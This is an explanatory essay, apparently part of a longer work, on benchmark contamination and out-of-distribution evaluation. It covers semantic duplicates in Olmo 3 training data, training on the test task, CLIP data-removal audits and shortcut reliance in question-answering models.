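The researchers embedded about 260 gigabytes of text, consisting of 1% of Olmo 3's pre-training data and all of its post-training data. They compared this text with MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. They then used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to judge whether the most similar texts were duplicates. By this method, they found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of the CodeForces problems.

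The researchers checked the judge against their own labels. On MBPP, it missed 16.5% of the pairs in which the training task included the test task, and called 4.5% of unrelated pairs duplicates. They conclude that these errors make their figures too low, but the share of items with at least one duplicate could instead be too high. If a judge wrongly flags 4.5% of unrelated texts and checks 100 texts per item, 99% of items will get at least one false match (1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰). The MBPP result doesn't depend on checking many texts, because the single most similar text was already a duplicate for 90% of the items.

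The CodeForces figure is less certain. The most similar text was a duplicate for only 28% of the problems, and the figure reached 76% because the search covered 100 texts per problem. The judge flagged none of the 46 hand-labelled pairs that were unrelated or only loosely related, but an error rate of 1% per pair would still give 63% of the problems a false match. A second check of the flagged pairs should have removed some errors, but under its prompt a pair counted if the training problem gave "significant algorithmic insight" into a major part of the test problem, which is a looser standard than being enough to solve it.

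The definition also covers different problems that the same algorithm solves. These made up 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of a sample of MBPP pairs. One MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any part of a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The same method solves both if you count each 0 as 1 and each 1 as −1, but noticing this is arguably part of the ability being tested.

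The published filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried each removed at most 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. The Olmo team had already filtered its data for shared n-grams, which had probably removed the pairs that were easiest to catch. Of the nine model reports that Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed, only the one for Gemini 2.5 mentions a filter based on meaning. Some developers now describe such filters in more detail. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes using both string matching and an assessment of meaning to compare 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items. That is about 5 million pairs, far fewer than a pre-training corpus would require.

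### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

To measure the effect of such texts, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on copies of one half, with worked solutions by a stronger model. They then tested it on both halves and, as a control, on a second benchmark from a similar field.

The copies were either exact or semantic duplicates. MuSR's murder mysteries are long stories, each generated from a tree of facts, that ask which of two suspects is guilty. The researchers made semantic duplicates of these by generating a new story from the same tree. They paraphrased ZebraLogic's logic-grid puzzles, sometimes also reordering the clues or replacing one category with another, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they reworded the tasks and generated different solutions.

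| Benchmark (control) | Training texts | Half trained on | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (True Detective) | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Same facts, new story | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
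| | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | Reworded tasks, new solutions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, and by 22 points with one kind of semantic duplicate. Exact and semantic duplicates worked equally well on the unseen half, which is not surprising, because a copy of some other mystery is just another mystery of the same kind. The model seems to have learned a method from its teacher. In a shorter run on exact copies, it reached 87.1% with solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6%, and 82.5% with solutions by GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%. Training on new mysteries that duplicate no test item would be a useful comparison. If they produced the same gain, the cause would be practice on this kind of story rather than duplication.

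Semantic duplicates did not help on ZebraLogic, and applying all three changes at once lowered accuracy to about 28% on both halves. Exact copies raised accuracy on the unseen half by 6.5 points. These results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data already contained exact copies of about half the benchmark.

On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half by 7.2 points. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 17 points, so this gain could be due to chance.

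The researchers also trained the model on texts from Olmo's data that were similar to the test items but weren't duplicates. Accuracy barely changed on MuSR and MBPP and fell to 22.9% on ZebraLogic. They conclude that similar topics don't explain the gains. The evidence for this is weak in the case of MuSR, because Olmo's data contained no mysteries of that kind, so even the closest texts were not very similar.

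### Contamination at a natural rate

Real training data contains far fewer duplicates than these fine-tuning sets. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated a realistic rate from their finding that, of the 0.1% of texts most similar to an MBPP item, about 40% were duplicates of it. That gives 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 duplicates of each item per 10,000 training examples.

They applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. They trained three base models on this mixture, on the 10,000 ordinary examples alone, and on a mixture with exact copies instead of semantic duplicates. The table gives accuracy on the other 125 mysteries.

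| Model | Clean, 5 passes | Semantic duplicates, 5 passes | Clean, 10 passes | Semantic duplicates, 10 passes | Exact copies, 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 57.4% | 56.5% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.8% | 59.0% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 56.4% | 69.0% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

After ten passes, the semantic duplicates had added 10 to 11 points on mysteries that none of the models had seen. The result is strongest for the two Qwen models. Olmo 3 showed no gain after five passes, and more than half of the later gap arose because the clean model got worse (*p* = 0.037).

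The rate is natural for MBPP but not for MuSR, which had no duplicates in Olmo's data. The experiment shows what might happen if murder mysteries of this kind were as common in training data as beginners' Python exercises. The duplicates also made up 5% of the examples in total, because the researchers duplicated all 125 mysteries at once. The models started at about 50%, the score expected from guessing between two suspects, so there was a lot of room for practice to help.

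### Whether the gains really stop at the benchmark

To call these gains shallow, we also need evidence that they don't extend to related tests, and the controls provide little. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on True Detective. That test may be so hard that a model could get better at reading mysteries without scoring higher, so a flat score is weak evidence against transfer. We also have no strong reason to expect practice on logic grids to help with ARC-Challenge's science questions. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their controls are imperfect and recommend choosing ones on which the model scores well above chance.

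*GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of whether software agents learn from business tasks, specifies in advance what knowledge should carry over from the training tasks to the test tasks. Otherwise, a lack of improvement may only mean that the training tasks contained nothing useful for the test tasks.

There was some transfer where the control was a closer match. Semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than either half of MBPP gained. The generated solutions had an explanatory comment above each line of code, which may have taught the model to program better. HumanEval also consists of short Python functions, so the gain might not extend much further, but it isn't shallow by the paper's definition. The Qwen3 model trained on MuSR duplicates also improved modestly on True Detective. MuSR is therefore the only one of the three benchmarks where semantic duplicates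 clearly raised the held-out score while the control stayed flat, and that control could hardly have shown transfer.

Applying these results to frontier models requires a further inference. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), an earlier version of the paper, argued that if its hypothesis was right, recent benchmark progress was weaker evidence of AI progress. The latest version limits the main conclusion to the benchmarks studied and warns against reading it as debunking language models' abilities. This narrower conclusion fits the evidence better, because the experiments used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and nobody outside the leading companies can search those companies' training data for duplicates. The researchers suspect that this data contains more duplicates than Olmo's, because developers now generate rewordings on a large scale. Even if it does, a much stronger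 model could gain less from them, since it may already know the method.

### Training on the test task

A model can benefit from practice without seeing duplicates of any test item. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call it "training on the test task" when developers use knowledge of the evaluation during training. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer data to pre-training or choose the mix of data that gives the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a direct way to do this, which is to rank web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and train on the highest-ranked ones. It uses the same kind of embedding comparison as the search for duplicates, but to select texts instead of removing them.

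Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard all this as legitimate but think it makes comparisons between models misleading. They tested 56 base models and fitted the equation

accuracy = *r* + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N*,

where *r* is the accuracy of guessing, *C* is the computing power used in pre-training and *c* is the point at which models start to beat chance. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

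Their remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same questions before comparing them. They did this with all 56 models, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The difference between newer and older models fell to half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. Differences between model families also largely disappeared. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen 1.5 models were well ahead of Llama 2, and the older Pythia models did no better than chance. Afterwards, all three had similar accuracy for the same amount of compute. Models with more compute still did better.

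The researchers also found good evidence that memorised test questions were not the main cause of newer models' lead on multiple-choice tests. Newer models had no significant advantage on ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag when they were scored by comparing the probabilities of the full answers. When the same questions listed the options and asked for a letter, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. A model that had memorised the answers should have had an advantage in both formats. On MMLU, switching from letters to full answers reduced the newer models' lead from about 7 points to less than 1.

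The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because 600,000 mathematics problems could teach a model mathematics. Practice on general multiple-choice questions can't have taught the older models much of what MMLU tests, so it must mostly have taught them the format. On GSM8K, the older models may have caught up by learning something that the newer ones already knew, in which case the newer models' original lead reflected a real difference in ability.

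The remedy also depends on suitable practice data. On MMLU-Pro and the hardest MATH problems, newer models kept a significant lead over older ones after the same practice. Most practice questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When the researchers cut these to four, the lead on MMLU-Pro was no longer significant.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on which dataset it practised on. Their alternative trains the model on a single labelled example, then has it practise on the test questions themselves, with a reward for giving the answer it gives most often. Before this practice, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning led the base model by an average of 27 points. Afterwards, the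 average lead almost disappeared, though a version trained on solutions by DeepSeek's R1 stayed ahead.

Part of the base model's recovery may be recall, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from memory. To test for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained the model on half of MATH-500 and tested it on the other half, but it may have memorised both halves. Their results on AIME 2025, which came out after the model, are better evidence that unfamiliarity with the task had held the base model back.

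Equal practice also makes benchmarks agree more about which models are better. Zhang (2026) reports that, in a comparison of 61 models on 24 benchmarks, the rankings from two benchmarks had an average Kendall's τ of 0.52 without practice. This is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, 0.52 means that they agree on 76% of pairs and disagree on 24%. The paper on this comparison, *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), still recommends ordinary testing for judging a model as released. Testing after equal practice measures what the model could achieve after adaptation.

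### Ordinary learning or an inflated score

We can see a gain on unseen questions as ordinary learning. People also get better at word problems by practising them, and a model that solves murder mysteries it has never seen has learned to solve murder mysteries. We can also see the gain as making the score misleading, because people take a high MuSR score as evidence that a model can reason about long texts in general, and the model may have reached it by practising on one narrow kind of story.

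These readings are compatible, because they concern different claims.

| Claim based on the score | Effect of practice on similar problems |
|---|---|
| The model can answer new questions from the same source | None, since the unseen questions test this directly |
| As released, it is the better of two models for this task | None, if the real task closely resembles the benchmark |
| It would still be the better model after fine-tuning | Unclear until both models have had the same practice |
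| Its developer gets more ability from the same compute | Unclear for the same reason |
| It has a wider ability, such as reasoning about long texts | Weakens the claim unless the model also improves on related tests |

The first reading is most persuasive when training covers the work people want done. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not need models to generalise far if they can train them on every common task.

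## Checking whether a test lies outside the training distribution

To find out whether a model can go beyond the tasks it was trained on, researchers often give it a test they call out of distribution, meaning that the test comes from a different kind of source than the training data. The label is of little use until someone specifies what is different about the test and checks that the training data lacks it. This is hard to check when the training data is a large part of the public web, and the best-documented attempts concern image models.

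### Five meanings of "out of distribution"

Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers on generalisation in language processing for Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*. They describe a dataset by the joint probability of its inputs *x* and answers *y*,

p(*x*, *y*) = p(*x*) × p(*y* | *x*).

The probability of seeing input *x* with answer *y* is p(*x*), how often the input occurs, times p(*y* | *x*), how likely the answer is for that input. Some researchers call a difference between training and test data covariate shift if only p(*x*) differs, label shift if only p(*y* | *x*) differs, and full shift if both do.

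Covariate shift covers very different cases, so an auditor needs finer distinctions. The examples below use the baker problem from earlier sections, in which a baker fills 6 boxes with 8 rolls each and sells 15 of the rolls, leaving 33.

| Sense | Example |
|---|---|
| A different mix of familiar inputs | A tenth of the training problems are about baking, but all the test problems are |
| Inputs of a kind never seen | The problem is in a language that the training data lacks |
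| A changed relation between input and answer | Every number is in base 9, so the answer is 37 |
| A new combination of known parts | The baker sells 25% of the rolls, and the training data has baking problems and percentage problems but none with both |
| Longer or harder instances | The baker makes twelve sales in a row |

The base-9 problem differs from the training data in what its numerals mean, though its story, language and method all fall within that data. A fair test would also have to state the base, which changes the input as well as the meaning of the numerals, so strictly this is a full shift.

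An experiment with CLIP shows how much the distinction can matter. CLIP is an OpenAI image model that learns from captioned images and classifies a new image by choosing the class name that best matches it. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models from scratch on photographs plus a controlled set of other styles, then tested every model on the same sketches.

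| Training data besides photographs | What is new in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | Sketches, and drawn images in general | 19.5% |
| Clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches | Sketches | 30.1% |
| The same styles, plus sketches of other objects | Sketches of these objects | 28.1% |
| The same styles, plus sketches of the tested objects | Only the particular images | 44.3% |

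Accuracy fell slightly after sketches of other objects were added to the training data, although they should have helped. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data without requiring the ability being tested. The model may have learned that a sketch always shows one of the objects it had seen sketched, and those objects were among the answer options. When the researchers instead used sketches of objects that were not answer options, accuracy rose to 36.9%. A test can therefore be closer to the training data in one respect and still be harder for the model.

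### Why a geometric definition doesn't help

Geometry seems to offer a definition of "outside the training distribution" that requires no judgement about styles or kinds. Each example is a point whose coordinates are its features, such as the brightness of each pixel. The convex hull of the training data is the smallest convex shape that contains all its points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Under this definition, a model interpolates if a new point falls inside the hull and extrapolates if it falls outside.

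Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show that with more than about 100 dimensions, almost every new point falls outside. A simpler shape helps explain why. Take the smallest box that contains all the training points, with sides parallel to the axes. The hull lies within this box, so a point outside the box is also outside the hull. With 1,000 random training points, a new point from the same source has a 2 in 1,001 chance of setting a new highest or lowest value on any one coordinate. With 1,000 independent coordinates, the chance that it does so at least once is

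1 − (999/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 86%.

The hull is much smaller than the box, so a new point is even more likely to fall outside the hull. For points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, the hull contains most new points only if there are more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* training points. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion training points, and a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

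Using learned features instead of pixels makes little difference. Balestriero and colleagues randomly selected some of the 512 features that a trained image network computes. With 10 features, 90% of ImageNet's test images fell inside the hull of about a million training images. This dropped to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30.

These were ordinary test photographs from the same source as the training photographs. A definition that puts nearly all of them outside can't separate a routine test from an unfamiliar one. The paper's result shows neural networks coping with inputs that are new only in this geometric sense, though its title might suggest that they routinely cope with new kinds of input. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that a point's position relative to the hull doesn't indicate how well a model will generalise. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*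 (2020) had already noted in an appendix that high-dimensional data requires extrapolation even when training and test data share a distribution.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that the data varies in far fewer dimensions. He compressed the 128 values in a network's last hidden layer to eight or fewer with almost no loss of accuracy, and most test images then fell inside the convex hull of the training images. But compression can create that result. For example, every corner of a cube lies outside the hull of the other corners, but flattening a many-dimensional cube onto a plane puts some corners inside the hull of the others. Whether a test counts as outside the training distribution therefore depends on which coordinates the researcher picks.

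Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to individual training examples predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did. Closeness is easier to use in an audit, and the first large audit of CLIP used it as a starting point.

### Removing the closest images

CLIP did far better than earlier models on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, and ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Both tests were out of distribution for models trained on ImageNet's photographs, but CLIP learned from web images, which include many drawings. Its original training data is private, though open versions were trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images.

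In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. An open CLIP model correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no similar image in LAION and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. But objects that people often draw may also be easy to recognise, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the similar images helped.

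The researchers therefore removed those images and retrained the model on the remaining data, which was no closer to the test images than ImageNet was. For each test image, they measured its similarity to the closest image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image with a higher similarity to the test image. If the closest ImageNet photograph to a sketched dog had a similarity of 0.6, for example, they deleted every LAION image whose similarity to the sketch was above 0.6.

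In the study, CLIP's full training set had 201 million images, drawn from ImageNet and a deduplicated version of LAION. Removing 8.3 million images close to those in ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on that test from 50.2% to 44.8%. Removing 5.7 million close to those in ImageNet-R lowered accuracy there from 72.9% to 69.5%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would score an estimated 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the closest images explained only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage on that test.

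### Removing a whole style

Many drawings remained in the training data, and the researchers said they had not measured true out-of-distribution performance. Several of them took up that question in a 2024 paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues). The paper distinguishes sample contamination, where the training data contains close matches to particular test images, from domain contamination, where it contains other images in the same style.

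To remove the style, the researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers. They ran the classifiers on 200 million LAION images and kept only the clearly natural images, which became LAION-Natural (57 million images), and the clear renditions, which became LAION-Rendition (16 million). They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained images in the wrong style. The table compares models trained on 57 million images each.

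| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When the training data contained no renditions, the model's accuracy on them fell by more than half, but it did slightly better on natural images. On most rendition tests, the ratio between the first and last models' scores stayed near 0.4 for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images.

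The two studies are compatible because they removed different things. The first deleted a sketch of a dog if it closely resembled a test sketch of a dog, but left many sketches of cats and chairs. The second study ran its classifiers on the 187 million images left after the first study's most thorough removal and found that at least 6.4%, or more than 11 million, were renditions. The model could still learn what drawings look like from those and what dogs look like from photographs. The training data therefore no longer contained images that closely resembled those in ImageNet-Sketch, but it still contained images in the same style.

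The raw accuracies in the two studies are not comparable because the training sets and tests differ. On sketches, the model in the first study lost 11% of its baseline accuracy, and on renditions, the model in the second lost 55%.

The claim in the second paper's abstract that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization" is too strong. A score of 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes, so a model can learn something about drawings from photographs. Part of that score may come from drawings that the filter missed, since about 5% of the images that the classifier accepted as natural in a labelled sample were not. But removing every drawn style at once is a severe condition. In the experiment by Kempf and colleagues, models trained on other drawn styles but no sketches closed about 43% of the gap between training on photographs alone and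 training on the right sketches.

### Distortions meant to be absent from the web

Researchers can invent an image style that is unlikely to be in the training data, instead of removing an existing style from it. An older test, ImageNet-C, adds blur, noise and compression marks to photographs, but the web already contains many such images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) replaces these with six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. Each distortion has five levels of strength, and the task is to choose among 16 categories such as dog, boat and chair.

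Li and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C. First, a search of LAION easily found images that resembled ImageNet-C's distortions. Second, models did worse on LAION-C, but a test can be hard without being unfamiliar, and the distortions were chosen partly because models struggled with them. Third, they used FID, a measure that compares the features of two whole image collections and is larger when they differ more. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. However, an average over whole collections can't rule out a small number of similar images, such as photo mosaics and glitch art, which do exist online. The evidence therefore supports the claim that LAION-C is further from the training data than ImageNet-C, but gives weaker support to the claim that nothing like it appears there.

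Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in 11,400 trials. The best models roughly matched the best person on three distortions and did much better on the other three. However, people beat every model on the strongest version of one distortion, which redraws the image as bent vertical lines. The comparison uses the best of 58 models and the best of 19 people for each distortion, so it is weak evidence of how a typical model or person performs.

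To check that the distorted images were still recognisable, they fine-tuned one model on other photographs with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. Gains this large also suggest that the model had little earlier training on these distortions. On a checkerboard of light and dark squares, the model already scored 88.2% before fine-tuning and rose to 97.8%, so that distortion was probably closer to its earlier training data.

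### Dividing a test by what the model has learned

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, asked how well pre-training had connected each test image with its label. They studied CLIP models that had been fine-tuned with other researchers' methods on some kinds of image, such as product photographs, and then tested on another kind. Before any fine-tuning, they computed the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for each image and its vector for the correct label. They discarded images that scored below 0.15, because many had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, because they often had the answer written in the picture. Of the remaining images, they called those that scored at least 0.21 "in-pretraining" and the rest "out-of-pretraining".

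| | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPood, the best single method | 84.7% | 57.1% | 27.6 points |
| Model also trained on the tested kind of image | 91.0% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |

The second row is a control. Even a model trained on the right kind of image did 15.2 points worse on the second group, so more than half of CLIPood's drop probably comes from those images being harder. Scores tended to be lower for small objects, for instance.

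The names of the two groups are also misleading. The score measures how well CLIP matches an image to its label, which is how it classifies images, so images with low scores are bound to include many of its mistakes. The training data may have included similar images that the model didn't learn well. Similarity to the nearest training image was a weaker predictor of accuracy after fine-tuning. The split is good for finding images that current methods handle badly, but it can't show what the training data contained.

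### A procedure for language models

Claims about language models often come without a check that the test lies outside the training distribution. Hupkes and colleagues needed a separate category, "assumed shift", for experiments whose authors simply assumed that the test data differed from the training data. The CLIP studies suggest how an auditor could check that assumption, for example for a test of word problems in base 9.

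The auditor starts by stating how the test differs from the training data and what is familiar. Hupkes and colleagues provide a card for recording the type of generalisation, which part of the distribution changes, where the change comes from and which stage of training it applies to. The stage matters because a test can be outside the fine-tuning data but inside the pre-training data. For the base-9 test, the entry might be "numerals in base 9; English, story types and solution methods familiar; claimed for all stages of training".

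If the training data is open, the auditor searches it for text of the same kind as the test, as well as for the test items themselves. Suppose a search for "base 9" and "base nine" returns 20,000 documents, and 10 of a random sample of 500 contain word problems. That suggests about 400 of the 20,000 contain them, with a 95% interval from about 220 to 730. The claim that the model never saw such problems in training is then false, and the auditor should describe them as "rare" instead.

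A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the material is absent from the training data, because some documents may use other words. Checking a sample by hand helps show how much the search misses. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, describes removing examples of particular constructions from a 100-million-word corpus. For each construction, the researchers also read 1,000 sentences that might contain it. One construction had about 11,000 candidate sentences. If a sample of 1,000 contained no examples, up to 0.3% of the candidates, or about 33 sentences, could still be examples at 95% confidence.

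If a filter misses many examples of a feature, it is safer to keep only text that clearly lacks the feature than to delete text that clearly has it. At its strictest setting, the CLIP researchers' rendition classifier found only about 40% of the renditions in a labelled sample. Deleting the images it found would have left most renditions in place, so LAION-Natural contains only images that another classifier identified as natural.

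Next, the auditor lists the training texts closest to each test item, and does the same for an ordinary test for comparison, as the first CLIP study did with ImageNet. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) describes three grades of closeness that suit this list: the same sentence, the same structure with other words, and a different structure with other words that still reveals the rule. For the base-9 test, these might be the item itself, another base-9 story and a lesson on converting between bases.

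Shared vocabulary is a poor guide to which training texts affect a model's test results. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained five small language models on Wikipedia and studied 15 points of grammar. For each, they estimated how much every training sentence had influenced the models' preference for correct sentences. They set aside sentences that their rules identified as direct examples, removed the 60,000 most influential of the others and retrained the models. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test had less effect.

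Retraining without the relevant text is the strongest check, but it is practical only for small models. For larger ones, the auditor can leave the text out of fine-tuning and claim only that the test lies outside the fine-tuning data. Researchers can also choose training data that is very unlikely to contain the feature being tested. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a model from scratch on machine-written children's stories, which should contain essentially no typing errors, and tested it on text with typing errors.

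A larger example is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, talkie's makers also trained a modern model with the same architecture and amount of computing for comparison. *Introducing talkie* describes testing models like talkie on HumanEval's Python problems, which no text from before 1931 could contain. Even this test isn't entirely outside the training distribution, because the prompts included Python functions as examples. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that every correct solution was a single simple line or a small change to one of those examples. An auditor should run such a test on the base model, because the makers used a language model as a judge when they trained the chat version, and its judgements could have passed on modern knowledge.

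If the training data is closed, none of this is possible, and the auditor should record the status as unknown. Results from open models can't establish the status of a closed one. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, estimates with 95% confidence that the training data of at least 90% of open models overlaps with a related image set by no more than 5%. It uses this estimate as a premise for calling the test out of distribution for closed models too. But closed models are not a random sample of open ones, and their developers could have trained on the same public images. For a closed model, the entry for the base-9 test would be "unknown; word problems in base 9 are available on the public web".

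## Whether success or failure out of distribution shows generalisation

Suppose an auditor has confirmed that a model's training data contained no word problems in base 9. The model's score on such problems is not enough to show whether it has learned arithmetic or only a stock of familiar examples. People nonetheless tend to conclude that it has learned arithmetic if it solves them, and that its earlier scores came from imitation if it fails.

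### The argument from success

The argument is that a model which succeeds on a test outside its training distribution must be able to generalise. It has three premises:

- The test really is outside the training distribution, which the previous section explained how to check.
- No shortcut solves the test.
- Success under this kind of change stands for success under others.

François Chollet made the best-known case for such tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a fixed task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can increase that skill with more training data or build the solution in. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns tasks that neither it nor its developers prepared for. In the 2023 version of their review, Hupkes and colleagues also justify such tests on practical grounds, since people need to know where they can rely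 on a model.

How strongly a success is evidence of generalisation depends on how likely a model without the ability would be to succeed. Suppose a model that has the ability passes a test 90% of the time and one that relies on a shortcut passes 60% of the time. If both kinds of model were equally likely beforehand, a pass raises the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to only 60%. If the model relying on a shortcut passed just 10% of the time, a pass would raise that probability to 90%.

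### Shortcuts that carry over to the new test

In some question-answering tasks, a model has to pick the answer out of a passage. It can often do this without understanding the passage or the question, by choosing a phrase close to words that appear in both. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) measured how much models trained on SQuAD relied on five such shortcuts. For each shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those it could solve and those it couldn't, and computed the relative drop in the models' accuracy from the first group to the second.

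They ranked the models by this drop and by accuracy on each of five other datasets that researchers use as out-of-distribution tests. The middle column below shows how well the two rankings agreed for each dataset (Kendall's τ). The last column shows how much a model relied on the same shortcuts after training on that dataset instead of SQuAD.

| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Average drop after training on it |
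|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.78 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.09 means the two rankings agree on 55% of pairs of models, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The ranking on SQuAD's own validation questions agrees with the shortcut ranking on 85% of pairs, so these questions are a better measure of reliance on shortcuts than two of the supposedly harder tests.

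The last column helps explain why. Models trained on the other datasets picked up the same types of shortcut, so using them can raise a model's score on the new test too. But this can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on TriviaQA learn the shortcuts strongly, yet TriviaQA scores still give the best ranking of the models. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting in SearchQA and Natural Questions distorts the rankings from those two datasets. They compared only a few specialised models, so the exact correlations are uncertain.

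Image tests have a similar problem. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues found that, for many kinds of change in the data, image classifiers' accuracy on the new data rises almost linearly with their in-distribution accuracy, after both are rescaled. ImageNetV2 shows the same pattern. This seems to suggest that improving a model in distribution also makes it generalise better.

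Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) offer a less reassuring explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* When ordinary scores and scores on the new data rise together, the change in the data may have left a shortcut intact. A change that breaks the shortcut should make models that rely on it do worse on the new data, even as their ordinary scores rise.

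In a hypothetical set of photographs of cows and camels, the background (grass or sand) matches the animal 95% of the time. One model identifies 85% of the animals by their shape, and another uses only the background. The background model scores higher on these photographs, with 95% against 85%, and also on new photographs where the background matches 90% of the time, with 90% against 85%. Only a test that breaks the link between background and animal reveals the model's reliance on the background. If the background matches 30% of the time, its score falls to 30%, while the shape model still scores 85%.

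### Whether one change stands for others

Even when a model doesn't rely on a shortcut, success under one change might not extend to another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned models from two families on 128 examples from one dataset and tested them on seven others. The table shows four of the results for the largest model in each family after training on SNLI, compared with the 50% that guessing would score.

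| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI (several genres of text) | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail (science questions) | 76.8% | 60.7% |
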